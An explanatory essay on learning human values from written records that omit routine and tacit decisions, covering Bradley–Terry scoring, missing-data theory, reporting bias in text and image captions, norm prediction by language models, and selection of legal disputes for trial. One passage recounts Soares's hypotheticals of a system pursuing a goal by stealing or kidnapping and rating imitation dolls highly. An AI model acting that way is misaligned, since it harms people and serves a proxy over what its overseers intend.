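# Learning human values from written records that omit routine and tacit decisions

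## How values are inferred from records, and what a missing decision does to the inference

Value learning is the inference of what people want or approve of from data about their choices, judgments or statements. Developers of AI systems rely on it because nobody can write a complete list of instructions that captures human values. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) described a machine told to cure cancer. The instruction doesn't forbid stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments, and few people giving it would think to forbid them. Soares examined the alternative of training a program on many labeled examples instead of writing the rules by hand, as engineers already do to recognize cats in video.

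The examples used to infer values come from records, which are stored traces of decisions, such as a court opinion, a note in a medical chart, a rating of a chatbot's answer, or a principle in an AI constitution (a developer's written statement of how a model should behave). In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 38 gigabytes of historical text to stand in for the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Roughly two thirds of that text, by length, comes from some 1.75 million legal documents. Legal documents cover matters that somebody thought worth regulating or fighting over, so they leave out most debts, favors and courtesies.

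A routine decision, such as returning a borrowed ladder, is one that nobody disputes or explains because everyone involved takes the answer for granted. A contested decision is one that people disagreed about enough to argue, sue, post or vote. Contested decisions often make up a much larger share of the written record than of all the decisions people make.

### From choices to scores

Inferring people's values from their choices requires an assumption about how they choose. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behavior, assumes that people act close to optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this assumption fits badly when the person is still learning the task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a more general scheme, which treats any behavior as a choice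 from a set of options and assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better ones. Often nobody has listed the options, so the system's designers have to guess them. If they guess wrong, the system may infer the wrong values even from an accurate record of what the person did.

The standard formula for choices between two options is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each option gets a score s, and the chance that a person chooses A over B is a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

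P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, A has a 95% chance. Training uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from choices. If people choose A 95% of the time, the best-fitting difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 95/5, about 2.9. The chances depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

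For chatbots, the options are answers to a prompt, and the human choices between them are called preference data. A reward model learns from those choices to score any answer to any prompt. Developers build reward models to score answers that no person has compared, which is also why gaps in the record matter.

### The recording filter

The recording filter is the chain of steps between a decision and its record. A decision arises, someone disputes it, someone gives reasons, someone writes it down, and someone keeps the file. A decision can skip a step, as when a clerk logs an undisputed payment, but each step stops some cases, and the losses compound. Suppose contested decisions pass each of the last three steps 90% of the time and routine ones pass each 50% of the time. Then 73% of contested decisions reach the archive, compared with 12.5% of routine ones. The ratio between the two rates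 is less than two to one at each step but nearly six to one after all three.

Whether the losses do harm depends on what drives them. Statisticians sort the possibilities with terms that go back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, a paper on when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the terms with a weighing scale:

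- *Missing completely at random.* The batteries die, and readings vanish by bad luck alone.
- *Missing at random.* The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but the analyst knows which surface each object stood on. Within each surface the gaps are still luck.
- *Missing not at random.* The scale fails more often under heavy objects, so the chance of a reading depends on the weight itself, the very thing the analyst wants to learn. The surviving readings look normal and are on average too light.

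The same text has an example closer to values: people with weak opinions may answer surveys less often.

Work on preference data usually assumes one of the milder conditions. Fang and colleagues note that standard analyses assume that the choice of what to compare is independent of the scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) requires that every pair of options have some chance of being compared and that the preference itself not affect whether its label is missing. If either requirement fails, the recorded data alone may not be enough to recover the true ranking.

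### Wrong frequencies

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 promises, people keep all 900 routine ones and break half of the 100 contested ones. The written record includes 1% of the routine cases and 90% of the contested ones.

| | Promises | Broken | Chance of a record | Records | Broken promises in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 0 | 1% | 9 | 0 |
| Contested | 100 | 50 | 90% | 90 | 45 |
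| All | 1,000 | 50 | | 99 | 45 |

In this example, people break 50 of 1,000 promises, or 5%. The record includes only 99 of those promises, 45 of them broken, so it shows a rate of 45% even though every entry is accurate. The odds in the record equal the true odds times the ratio of the two recording rates. The true odds of breaking a promise are 50 to 950. A broken promise has a 90% chance of being recorded and a kept one has a 5.7% chance (54 in 950), so selective recording multiplies the odds by nearly 16. More data would not correct the error, because a million promises recorded at the same rates would still give about 45%, only with a narrower margin of error.

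People break half of the contested promises, and the record shows the same rate, so an analyst who only wants to know how disputes over promises turn out can use the record as it stands. An analyst who also has a register of all 1,000 promises, marked routine or contested, can recover the true rate of 5% by giving more weight to the kind of promise that is rarely recorded. For an analyst who has only the 99 records, the other promises are missing not at random, and no calculation on the records will give the true rate.

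Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured a filter of this sort on Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could rate whatever song was playing. In 2006 they asked listeners to rate ten songs picked at random, then compared the answers of 5,400 people with the ratings the same people had earlier entered by choice. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. Across the whole study, about 1,700 of the new ratings were for songs the listener had rated before, and these agreed well with the old ratings, so changes of mind do not explain the gap.

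The listeners' answers suggest that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. In the survey, 94% said they rate songs they love "very often" and 78% said so of songs they hate, but only 37% said so of songs they feel neutral about. Part of the difference in ratings arose before listeners chose what to rate, because they could steer the station toward music they liked and so heard less of what they would have rated low. Marlin and colleagues say this difference alone does not prove that the data were missing not at random, but they find it compelling together with the survey.

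### Wrong weights and thresholds

Value learning usually turns frequencies into scores, and errors in the frequencies carry over to the scores. If each promise is a choice between keeping and breaking it, the true frequencies give keeping a lead of 2.9 on the Bradley–Terry scale, while the 99 records give it a lead of only 0.18. Anyone reading the scores fitted to those records would conclude that people hardly care whether they keep a promise.

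The filter can also hide how much a particular consideration counts. Suppose people break a promise when the hardship of keeping it outweighs the other person's need, and quarrel only when the two are nearly equal. When one clearly outweighs the other, they keep or break the promise without comment, and the case goes unrecorded. The record then contains only cases of mild hardship with mild need and severe hardship with severe need, and people break about half of their promises in both groups. Hardship seems to make no difference, even though it determines the outcome in many unrecorded cases. Separately, if a record contains too many broken promises, estimates of how much hardship excuses breaking one will usually be too low.

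A record of choices can also omit how carefully people examined the options. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) notes that an even split between two answers has two possible causes. The answers may be about equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that a hurried judge misses, such as a subtle error in fluent prose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both cases imply a small difference in value. Xing models the logarithm of the odds as a default tendency plus attention times the true difference in value, and proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate these three quantities.

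In an example from the same paper, the filter changes the ranking even though the majority favors the better answer in every pair. Three answers A, B and C have true values 2, 1 and 0. Judges compare B with C carefully but only glance at the pairs that include A, so the log-odds are 5 units for B over C and 1 unit each for A over B and A over C. With C set at zero and the units small, the fitted scores are about 3.3 for B and 2.7 for A, because B's large margin over C raises its score above A's. This result assumes equal numbers of each comparison. A ranks first again if the record contains the B–C comparison less than a third as often as each of the others.

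Xing found that human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, contain cycles that no set of scores can reproduce and that sampling noise alone does not explain. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but preferences that are actually circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, could produce them too. Fang and colleagues list circular preferences as a known limit of the model.

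### Considerations that never vary

Some considerations get no weight because all the recorded options satisfy them equally. Let the score of an answer be 2 × helpfulness + w × honesty, where w is the weight to be learned. Answer A has a helpfulness of 3 and answer B of 2, and both are fully honest, with an honesty of 1. The difference that enters the Bradley–Terry formula is

2 × (3 − 2) + w × (1 − 1) = 2

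and w has dropped out. People who would sacrifice everything for honesty and people who care nothing for it would leave identical records. A training method that favors small weights will settle on zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the general result. If a quantity that depends only on the prompt is added to every answer's score, it becomes a common factor in the numerator and denominator of the choice probability and cancels. The paper also proves that the quantity doesn't change which behavior is best under the training objective. The cancellation is therefore harmless as long as every answer the system could give shares the quantity. Honesty doesn't meet this condition because, although it was constant among the recorded answers, a new answer can lack it. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a related gap. If people have only compared poems with poems and code with code,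 the data give no basis for scoring a poem against a program.

Soares argued that the danger comes from considerations that seem "too obvious" to include. A training set might pair happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, but contain no mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. The simplest rule that fits such data may give the dolls the highest rating. Strong optimization makes this worse because, in a line Soares quotes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Soares wanted systems that detect the dimensions on which they have no data and ask about them, but had no method for building them. Such a system might ask about so many irrelevant dimensions, such as wind patterns and altitude, that its programmers would lose interest before it asked whether happy people need brains.

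Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that language models have weakened this worry. An older puzzle in AI safety was how a cleaning robot could learn to throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone. They argue that today's models already have that knowledge, and that a user can simply tell one to behave as a human janitor would. This is a good reply if the worry assumes a system that starts from nothing and sees only labeled outcomes. But the knowledge still has to come from text, and writers tend to leave out what everybody knows. A system can also represent what people take for granted without giving it any weight in choosing what to do, a point Soares had already made.

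### Stated reasons and tacit grounds

Many records include reasons, but these may not reveal all the values behind a decision. The decision may also rest on a tacit ground, a consideration that influenced the decider but that the decider did not or could not state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of such knowledge in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Medical students likewise cannot use the lists of symptoms they learn from textbooks until they have practiced at the bedside.

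Polanyi also reported experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables and received an electric shock after some of them. They soon came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but when the experimenters asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. A system that learned from their answers would have been wrong about what guided them, and it would have done better to learn from their reactions. Polanyi thought analysis could partly uncover what guides people, since studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but he held that such analysis is always incomplete.

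Leibo and colleagues make a similar distinction for social rules. An explicit norm is one that people can state as a rule, such as a law or a proverb. An implicit norm is one that a community applies consistently without shared wording for it. Examples include how close to stand to someone in conversation and how much to tip. People used to tipping can tell a mean tip from a decent one but would struggle to write down the standard. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding", participants condemned acts such as eating one's own dead dog and gave reasons such as the risk of illness. When reminded that the meat was fully cooked, they dropped that reason but still condemned the act. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to an implicit norm that the participants could not put into words. That explanation is a theory, but whether or not it is right, a transcript that stopped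 after the first answer would have recorded a health concern that the participants' judgment did not depend on.

A system that learns only from the law loses little where implicit and explicit norms agree, as they do that snatching a purse is wrong. But the two can conflict, as on a road Leibo and colleagues describe, where the posted limit is 65 miles per hour but everyone expects everyone else to drive at 75. Other drivers honk at those who keep to the legal limit, and the same driver may obey it one day and keep up with traffic the next.

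## Texts and captions that leave out the obvious

In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, the word "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used such counts in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* to challenge the assumption, common among researchers who extracted general knowledge from text, that the more often people write about something, the more common it is. Reporting bias is their term for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In the same text, plane crashes come up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and only 83 plane crashes. Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base, at one point implied that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from earlier times.

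In one of their comparisons, which concerns a social expectation, "was late" appears about 369,000 times and "was on time" about 24,000 times. A system that treated each mention as one person's choice would estimate that people are late 94% of the time and would score being late 2.7 higher than being on time on the Bradley–Terry scale.

### Why speakers omit what hearers know

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation is cooperative and that speakers contribute what its purpose requires at each point. Christian Lehmann's *Cooperative principle* lists Grice's maxims. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be as informative as the exchange requires but no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). The University of Edinburgh's *Implicature* compares the maxims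 to contractual obligations, which people can break but with consequences. Someone who hears about "the man with two legs" will wonder why the speaker mentioned his legs.

The maxim of quantity accounts for much of what text lacks. People mention that a pencil is blue or that a man has one leg, but someone who reports paying for a book doesn't usually add that they then owned it. Gordon and Van Durme add that writers also choose what interests their readers. A report on a forest fire covers the homes destroyed and the people killed, even when neither is surprising, but not the chipmunks. How often people mention something therefore depends on both how unusual it is and how much they care about it, and counting mentions can't separate the two. Some knowledge, such as the fact that solid objects keep their shape, may never appear in text because people acquire it before they can speak.

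### Whether larger models recover missing facts

A language model does more than count phrases, so it might recover facts that writers seldom state. The early evidence was mixed. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested several models that are tiny by later standards. Three of them, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, gave better estimates than raw phrase counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating. But they exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. BERT, trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people, overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa, trained on web text, overestimated how often they are murdered or arrested.

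Color allowed a cleaner test, because researchers could ask people for the right answer. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, had crowdworkers rate how often 521 familiar objects come in each of 11 colors. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". For objects with one typical color, text-only models' answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with the phrase counts and only 0.40 with the human ratings. A model also trained on images recovered the colors better, and Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone limits what a model can understand.

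A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with models up to several hundred times larger. For objects with one typical color, picking the color that most often precedes the object's name in books is right 44% of the time, and RoBERTa did no better. Given five worked examples in the prompt, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM scored 82% and 81%. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, had found no benefit from size, but they compared only small models.

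Liu and colleagues caution that they counted only phrases of two or three words. Longer passages may well state that bananas are yellow, and larger models may be better at retaining that information. If so, scale helped the models use information that was already in the text, and the result is not evidence that scale can supply information no writer recorded.

Models had more trouble with events than with colors. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) found in *Event knowledge in large language models* that models almost always rated a teacher buying a laptop as more likely than a laptop buying a teacher. The models were less consistent in rating a nanny tutoring a boy as more likely than a boy tutoring a nanny. Both tutoring events are possible, so a model needs to know which is more common, and reporting bias distorts that kind of knowledge.

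### What captions leave out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, reopened the question for models that learn from images paired with text. Someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to state that 37 people are standing behind a field. From Grice's maxims, Kamath and colleagues predicted that captions would lack four kinds of information:

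- *Spatial relations.* "A cat and a dog" is enough for most purposes, and "left of" raises the question of whose left.
- *Counts.* "A group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats", and readers rarely need the number.
- *Negation.* Nobody writes that a picture of a cat and a dog contains no parrots.
- *Time.* If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will come down afterward.

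To check the prediction, they searched the training data of several models for keywords such as "left of", "before", "not" and the numbers from two to ten. They then read samples of the matches to estimate how many were relevant, since a phrase like "jeans under $25" contains "under" but describes no spatial relation. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, only about 0.1% of captions describe one of the spatial relations they looked for, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

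They also built a multiple-choice test for each kind of information. In the spatial test, a model is given a picture of two household objects and picks the caption that places them correctly. In the negation test, only one of the four captions is correct, and the other three deny something true of the object ("not red" for a red car). People answer essentially every question correctly. The table compares the share of LAION captions that contain each kind of information with the scores of three types of model. OpenCLIP was trained only on LAION, Molmo was trained on captions by people who were told to include detail, and the training data of OpenAI's o1 is not public.

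| | Share of LAION captions | Score from guessing | OpenCLIP (five sizes) | Molmo 7B-D | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 25% | 26–31% | 88% | 98% |
| Counts | 1.7% | 11% | 43–64% | 84% | 88% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 25% | 12–13% | 41% | 65% |
| Time | 0.2% | 50% | 52–59% | 81% | 97% |

OpenCLIP did best relative to guessing on counts, the kind of information its training captions contain most often. It scored worse than guessing on negation because it ignores the word "not" and so tends to choose captions that name something the object has.

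Kamath and colleagues then compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. Errors on ordinary object recognition fall steeply as models and data grow. Errors on the spatial and temporal questions did not fall, and errors on negation stayed near 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered scores on three of the four tests, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out much the same things.

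The paper's title claims more than these results establish. OpenCLIP learns by matching images to their captions, and it can usually match them from the main objects alone, so it may ignore "left of" even when a caption includes it. Models that generate text did much better, and the commercial ones in the study date from 2024. Because their training data is secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from deliberately collected data.

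The result is also compatible with the earlier one on color. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so each mention of a color helps a model recognize it on other objects. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so a model needs far more examples to learn what "before" looks like.

### Asking for what is missing

In the same paper, Kamath and colleagues tested a remedy by asking people to caption 100 photographs under one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from the existing datasets COCO, LLaVA and PixMo, the last of which is part of Molmo's training data. The researchers wrote the fourth to ask for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

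| Instructions | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| All four kinds | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

The LLaVA and PixMo instructions call for positions and counts, and Kamath and colleagues report that captions written under them contain two to three times as much of both as captions written under COCO's instructions. In this table, spatial relations rise by that much, but counts somewhat less than double. Negation and time became common only when the instructions called for them. Requiring captions of at least 50 words roughly doubled the spatial relations and counts but produced no negation or time, so people who write more mostly add more of what they already tend to include.

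Training on more counting examples helped one model slightly. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4% after extra training on data in which 39% of the examples involved counting, the same share that the new instructions had produced. The same amount of ordinary data raised the score to 50.7%. The added examples came from an existing set of counting questions, so nobody has yet trained a model on a large set of captions written under the new instructions.

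The remedy only partly works for values. The captioners could see how many cats there were but had no reason to say so. Similarly, people can state many of the considerations behind a routine decision if someone asks, for example that they would never read a guest's diary. But they can't state tacit considerations, and instructions won't elicit a consideration that their writer has overlooked. Soares's proposal for systems that ask about missing dimensions faced a similar difficulty.

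### From facts to norms

Norms are easier to learn from text than facts such as the color of bananas, because people react when someone breaks a norm. Gordon and Van Durme noted that a sentence like "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals what the speaker expected. Similarly, an angry post about a host who read a guest's diary implies that hosts shouldn't do so. Text that greatly exaggerates how often people are late may still contain enough apologies and complaints to teach a model that lateness is bad, even though the model would get the frequency wrong.

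This approach has limits. When Shwartz and Choi gave their models sentences about disappointed expectations, accuracy usually fell, because the models handled negation badly. Larger models may do better, but many reactions contain little information. *Reading the Room* (2026) notes that people often punish a breach with silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the broken rule. The benchmark *SCENE* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can infer a group chat's hidden norm from such responses. Norms that nobody breaks provoke no reactions, so models cannot learn them this way.

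Direct tests of unwritten norms have produced mixed results. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported that BERT's internal representations could be used to rate actions as things one should or shouldn't do. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviors with 15 settings to make 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans rate how appropriate the cases were from 0 to 9, then asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did, and three other models beat at least 96% of participants.

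The comparison favors the models somewhat, since they predicted an average while the participants gave their own opinions. It is still strong evidence that text contains a great deal of information about norms that nobody formally writes down. The remaining errors look partly like reporting bias. All four models rated kissing at the movies as 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than people did, perhaps because films and novels show the kiss but omit the annoyance of people sitting nearby. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less acceptable than people did, and Strimling and colleagues suspect that the participants were thinking of hymns and scripture.

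Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether models apply such norms unprompted. In a typical scene, someone who is cooking asks for "the mug" when one clean mug and two dirty ones are within reach. The models picked the expected object 44% of the time on average. When the researchers gave the models a list of the relevant norms, such as cooking with clean tools, the average rose to 70.5%, and GPT-4.1's score rose from 60% to 99.6%. Abrams and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the norms because people rarely write them down, just as they rarely write that you shouldn't use a stranger's toothbrush.

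The list of norms may instead have told the models which of several reasonable answers the researchers wanted. When the researchers tried out the 51 original scenes on people, only 31% to 65% of the responses, depending on the norm, picked the expected object and nothing else. Most of the models were also small. But GPT-4.1 is not, and its 60% is hard to attribute to ignorance alone when GPT-4.5, released less than two months earlier, predicted Americans' judgments of 555 everyday situations so well. A more likely explanation is the gap Soares described between representing what people take for granted and acting on it. Strimling and colleagues asked their models about the norm, whereas the person who wanted a mug did not mention one.

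## Disputes that go to trial and disputes that settle

Few legal claims get a judge's decision, which limits how much court files can make up for text that leaves out the obvious. In those decisions, judges write down what somebody did and whether the law allowed it. Lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of their clients' winnings must file a confidential statement when a claim for injury or property damage ends, even if the client gets nothing. Helland, Klerman and colleagues obtained these statements for 2004 to 2013 for *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017). Of 292,689 claims, the parties settled 84%, clients abandoned 13%, and courts decided 1.3%. Nearly half of the claims ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

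Settlement therefore filters disputes early, before a judge can decide a case or choose whether to write an opinion on it. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that parties do not settle at random, so the few cases left for the courts are not a fair sample of all disputes. Later research on the question starts from their model.

### Why close cases reach trial

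Priest and Klein placed each dispute at a point y on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law requires. The legal standard is a point y* on the same line. The plaintiff wins if y is at or above y*, and otherwise the defendant wins. In a traffic accident claim, y might be the car's speed and y* the speed limit.

The court in this model always decides correctly, but neither party knows y exactly. Each estimates y with an independent error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Each party then uses its estimate and the likely size of the error to calculate the plaintiff's chance of winning. The plaintiff's figure is P_p and the defendant's is P_d.

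Whether they settle depends on money. Let J be the damages at stake, C_p and C_d the two sides' costs of going to trial, and S_p and S_d their costs of settling. The least the plaintiff will accept is what a trial would bring on average, minus the cost of the trial and plus the cost of settling:

P_p × J − C_p + S_p

The most the defendant will pay is

P_d × J + C_d − S_d

The case goes to trial when the plaintiff's minimum is higher than the defendant's maximum. With C for the combined costs of trial and S for the combined costs of settling, this condition becomes

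P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, a trial would cost each side $15,000, and settling would cost each side $2,500. A trial would then cost the two sides $25,000 more in total than settling, which is 25% of the stakes, so they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than 25 percentage points. If the plaintiff estimates a 60% chance and the defendant estimates 50%, the plaintiff will accept as little as $47,500 and the defendant will pay up to $62,500, so they settle. If the plaintiff instead estimates 80%, its minimum rises to $67,500 and they go to trial. An uncertain outcome is not enough to cause a trial, since two parties who both think the plaintiff has an even chance will settle to avoid the extra cost.

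Large disagreements about the plaintiff's chance of winning are much more likely near the legal standard, y*. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee (2025) give an example in which the defendant's estimate of y is one standard deviation below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly y*, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees 16%, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below y*, the chances are 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap of about 2 points. The parties disagree equally about the facts in both cases, but in the second they both expect the defendant to win. With a threshold of 25 points, only the first case goes to trial.

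The same threshold implies that about 28% of disputes exactly on the legal standard go to trial, compared with about 7% of those two standard deviations away and 1% of those three away.

*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives a more concrete version, in which the speed limit is 30 miles per hour and each party's estimate of the car's speed is off by up to 5. If the driver was going 50, the estimates might be 45 and 55, and both sides know that the driver will lose. If the driver was going 30, the plaintiff might estimate 35 and the defendant 25, so each expects to win.

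### How the five hypotheses have fared

Klerman and Lee find five hypotheses in Priest and Klein's article. Priest and Klein supported them with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman (2016) gave the first formal proofs in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | In theory | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes | True in nearly all models | Strong |
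| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' share of trial victories approaches 50% | True in the original model and some newer ones | Weak and partly negative |
| Fifty-percent bias | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if estimates are very accurate, otherwise only sometimes | Weak and partly negative |
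| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | True in the original model as estimates become very accurate | Weak and partly negative |
| No inferences | Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the judges | False under plausible assumptions | Little, but clearly negative |

As σ shrinks, trials come from an ever thinner strip of disputes around y*. In a thin enough strip, about as many disputes lie on one side of the standard as on the other, so plaintiffs win about 50% of the time. Lee and Klerman also prove that in this limit the win rate does not depend on how disputes are spread along the rest of the line.

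Most studies find that plaintiffs do not win half of all trials. Klerman and Lee point out that this is a poor test of the 50% prediction, which applies only when the two sides estimate the outcome very accurately and have equal stakes. The economist Joel Waldfogel used a better test, comparing kinds of cases with different trial rates. Plaintiffs won close to half of the trials in kinds of cases where about 10% went to trial, but win rates varied widely where trials were common.

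One side in a dispute often has more at stake than the other. A surgeon who loses a malpractice trial may lose patients as well as money, and so has reason to settle any claim that might succeed and fight only the weak ones. Daniel Kessler and colleagues checked this across many kinds of cases and found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

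The hypothesis that win rates reveal nothing would, if true, be the most damaging one for learning from verdicts. Priest and Klein believed it because they thought parties predicted verdicts very accurately. About 1% of American cases went to trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled. But judges end many cases on motions before trial, and plaintiffs drop others. Klerman and Lee estimate that about two thirds of American cases settle, and report that the rate is often 20% or lower in other countries.

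A lower settlement rate suggests that the parties' estimates are less accurate, so a wider range of disputes reaches trial and the win rate better reflects the mix of all disputes. Suppose 80% of disputes lie one standard deviation above the standard and 20% lie one standard deviation below it. Both groups are equally far from the standard, so their disputes are equally likely to go to trial, and plaintiffs win 80% of the trials. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), Klerman and Lee concluded that selection weakens the effect of a legal change on win rates but does not remove it. The only direct test they know of supports this conclusion. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue found that plaintiffs in discrimination cases win less often in recessions, when people who lose their jobs have more reason to sue even if their case is weak.

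An overall rate of two thirds may not hold for a particular kind of case. In New York, the parties settled 98.5% of the claims that clients did not abandon, close to the figure Priest and Klein had in mind. Plaintiffs nevertheless won only 29% of the cases courts decided. Unequal stakes could explain the difference.

Without a model of settlement, an analyst can infer almost nothing about how settled claims would have ended. In New York, the plaintiffs' win rate across all settled and decided claims could be anywhere from 0.5%, if they would have lost every settled claim, to 98.9%, if they would have won every one. *Multilevel Selection in Litigation Data* (2018) uses similar bounds to allow for both settled and dropped cases. Its results suggest that some earlier conclusions about making the loser pay the winner's legal costs may not hold if selection is extreme.

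### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, both parties are equally well informed. Screening models, which Ivan P'ng and Lucian Bebchuk introduced in the 1980s, assume instead that one side knows how strong the case is while the other knows only how strong such cases tend to be. The less informed side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose patients sue equal numbers of careless and careful doctors. Careless doctors would lose 80% of trials, and careful ones would lose 20%. Each doctor knows which kind he is, but the patients do not. Damages are $100,000, and a trial costs each side $10,000. A careless doctor expects a trial to cost him $90,000 and will accept any demand below that. A careful doctor expects it to cost him $30,000. If patients demand just under $30,000, everyone settles. If they demand just under $90,000, the careless doctors pay and the careful ones go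 to trial, where patients net $10,000 on average. The higher demand brings in about $50,000 per patient on average, so patients make it.

If every claim in this example went to trial, patients would win half of them. They win 20% of the claims that are actually tried, because every claim against a careless doctor settles. The claims that reach trial favor the better-informed side and include the most one-sided ones, rather than being close calls. In signaling models, the informed side makes the offer, and a case is more likely to go to trial the closer it is to a certain win for that side.

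Klerman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that one side knows everything and the other nothing. An employee who sues over a dismissal knows how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows how her work compared with other employees' work, but each also knows something about the other matter. When both sides have partial and overlapping information, close cases are again the most likely to reach trial in most versions of the model, but plaintiffs don't necessarily win half of them. A party that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer settles nearly all the cases it would probably lose, so it wins most of the trials. Klerman and colleagues warn that a side may win most trials even though the law or evidence in each case favors it only slightly.

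### Comparing settled cases with tried ones

The best way to test for selection is to compare tried cases with settled ones, but information about settled cases is rarely plentiful. Three studies found unusual sources of that information.

For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judge whether a medical error had injured the patient. Trial verdicts resolved 91 (10%) of the 889 claims in which reviewers found an error, and 117 (23%) of the 515 in which they found an injury but no error. A system that learned only from the verdicts would therefore be learning from a sample in which 44% of claims involved errors, compared with 63% in the two groups combined.

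The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which may have exaggerated the difference. Plaintiffs won 21% of the verdicts but received money in 61% of the claims that ended out of court. A reviewer who tended to find errors where somebody had paid would have judged the tried claims weaker than they were. The researchers told reviewers to ignore the outcome but had no practical way to hide it.

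In *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (2012), Klerman used a natural experiment from medieval England, where crime victims or their relatives brought their own prosecutions and could settle them for money. From 1239 to 1263, judges often sent defendants to trial even after a settlement. This was possible because jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already. In one case from 1247, Ivo Quarel had struck a man in the head with a hatchet and framed him for theft. The two had settled, but the jury still convicted Quarel, and he had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

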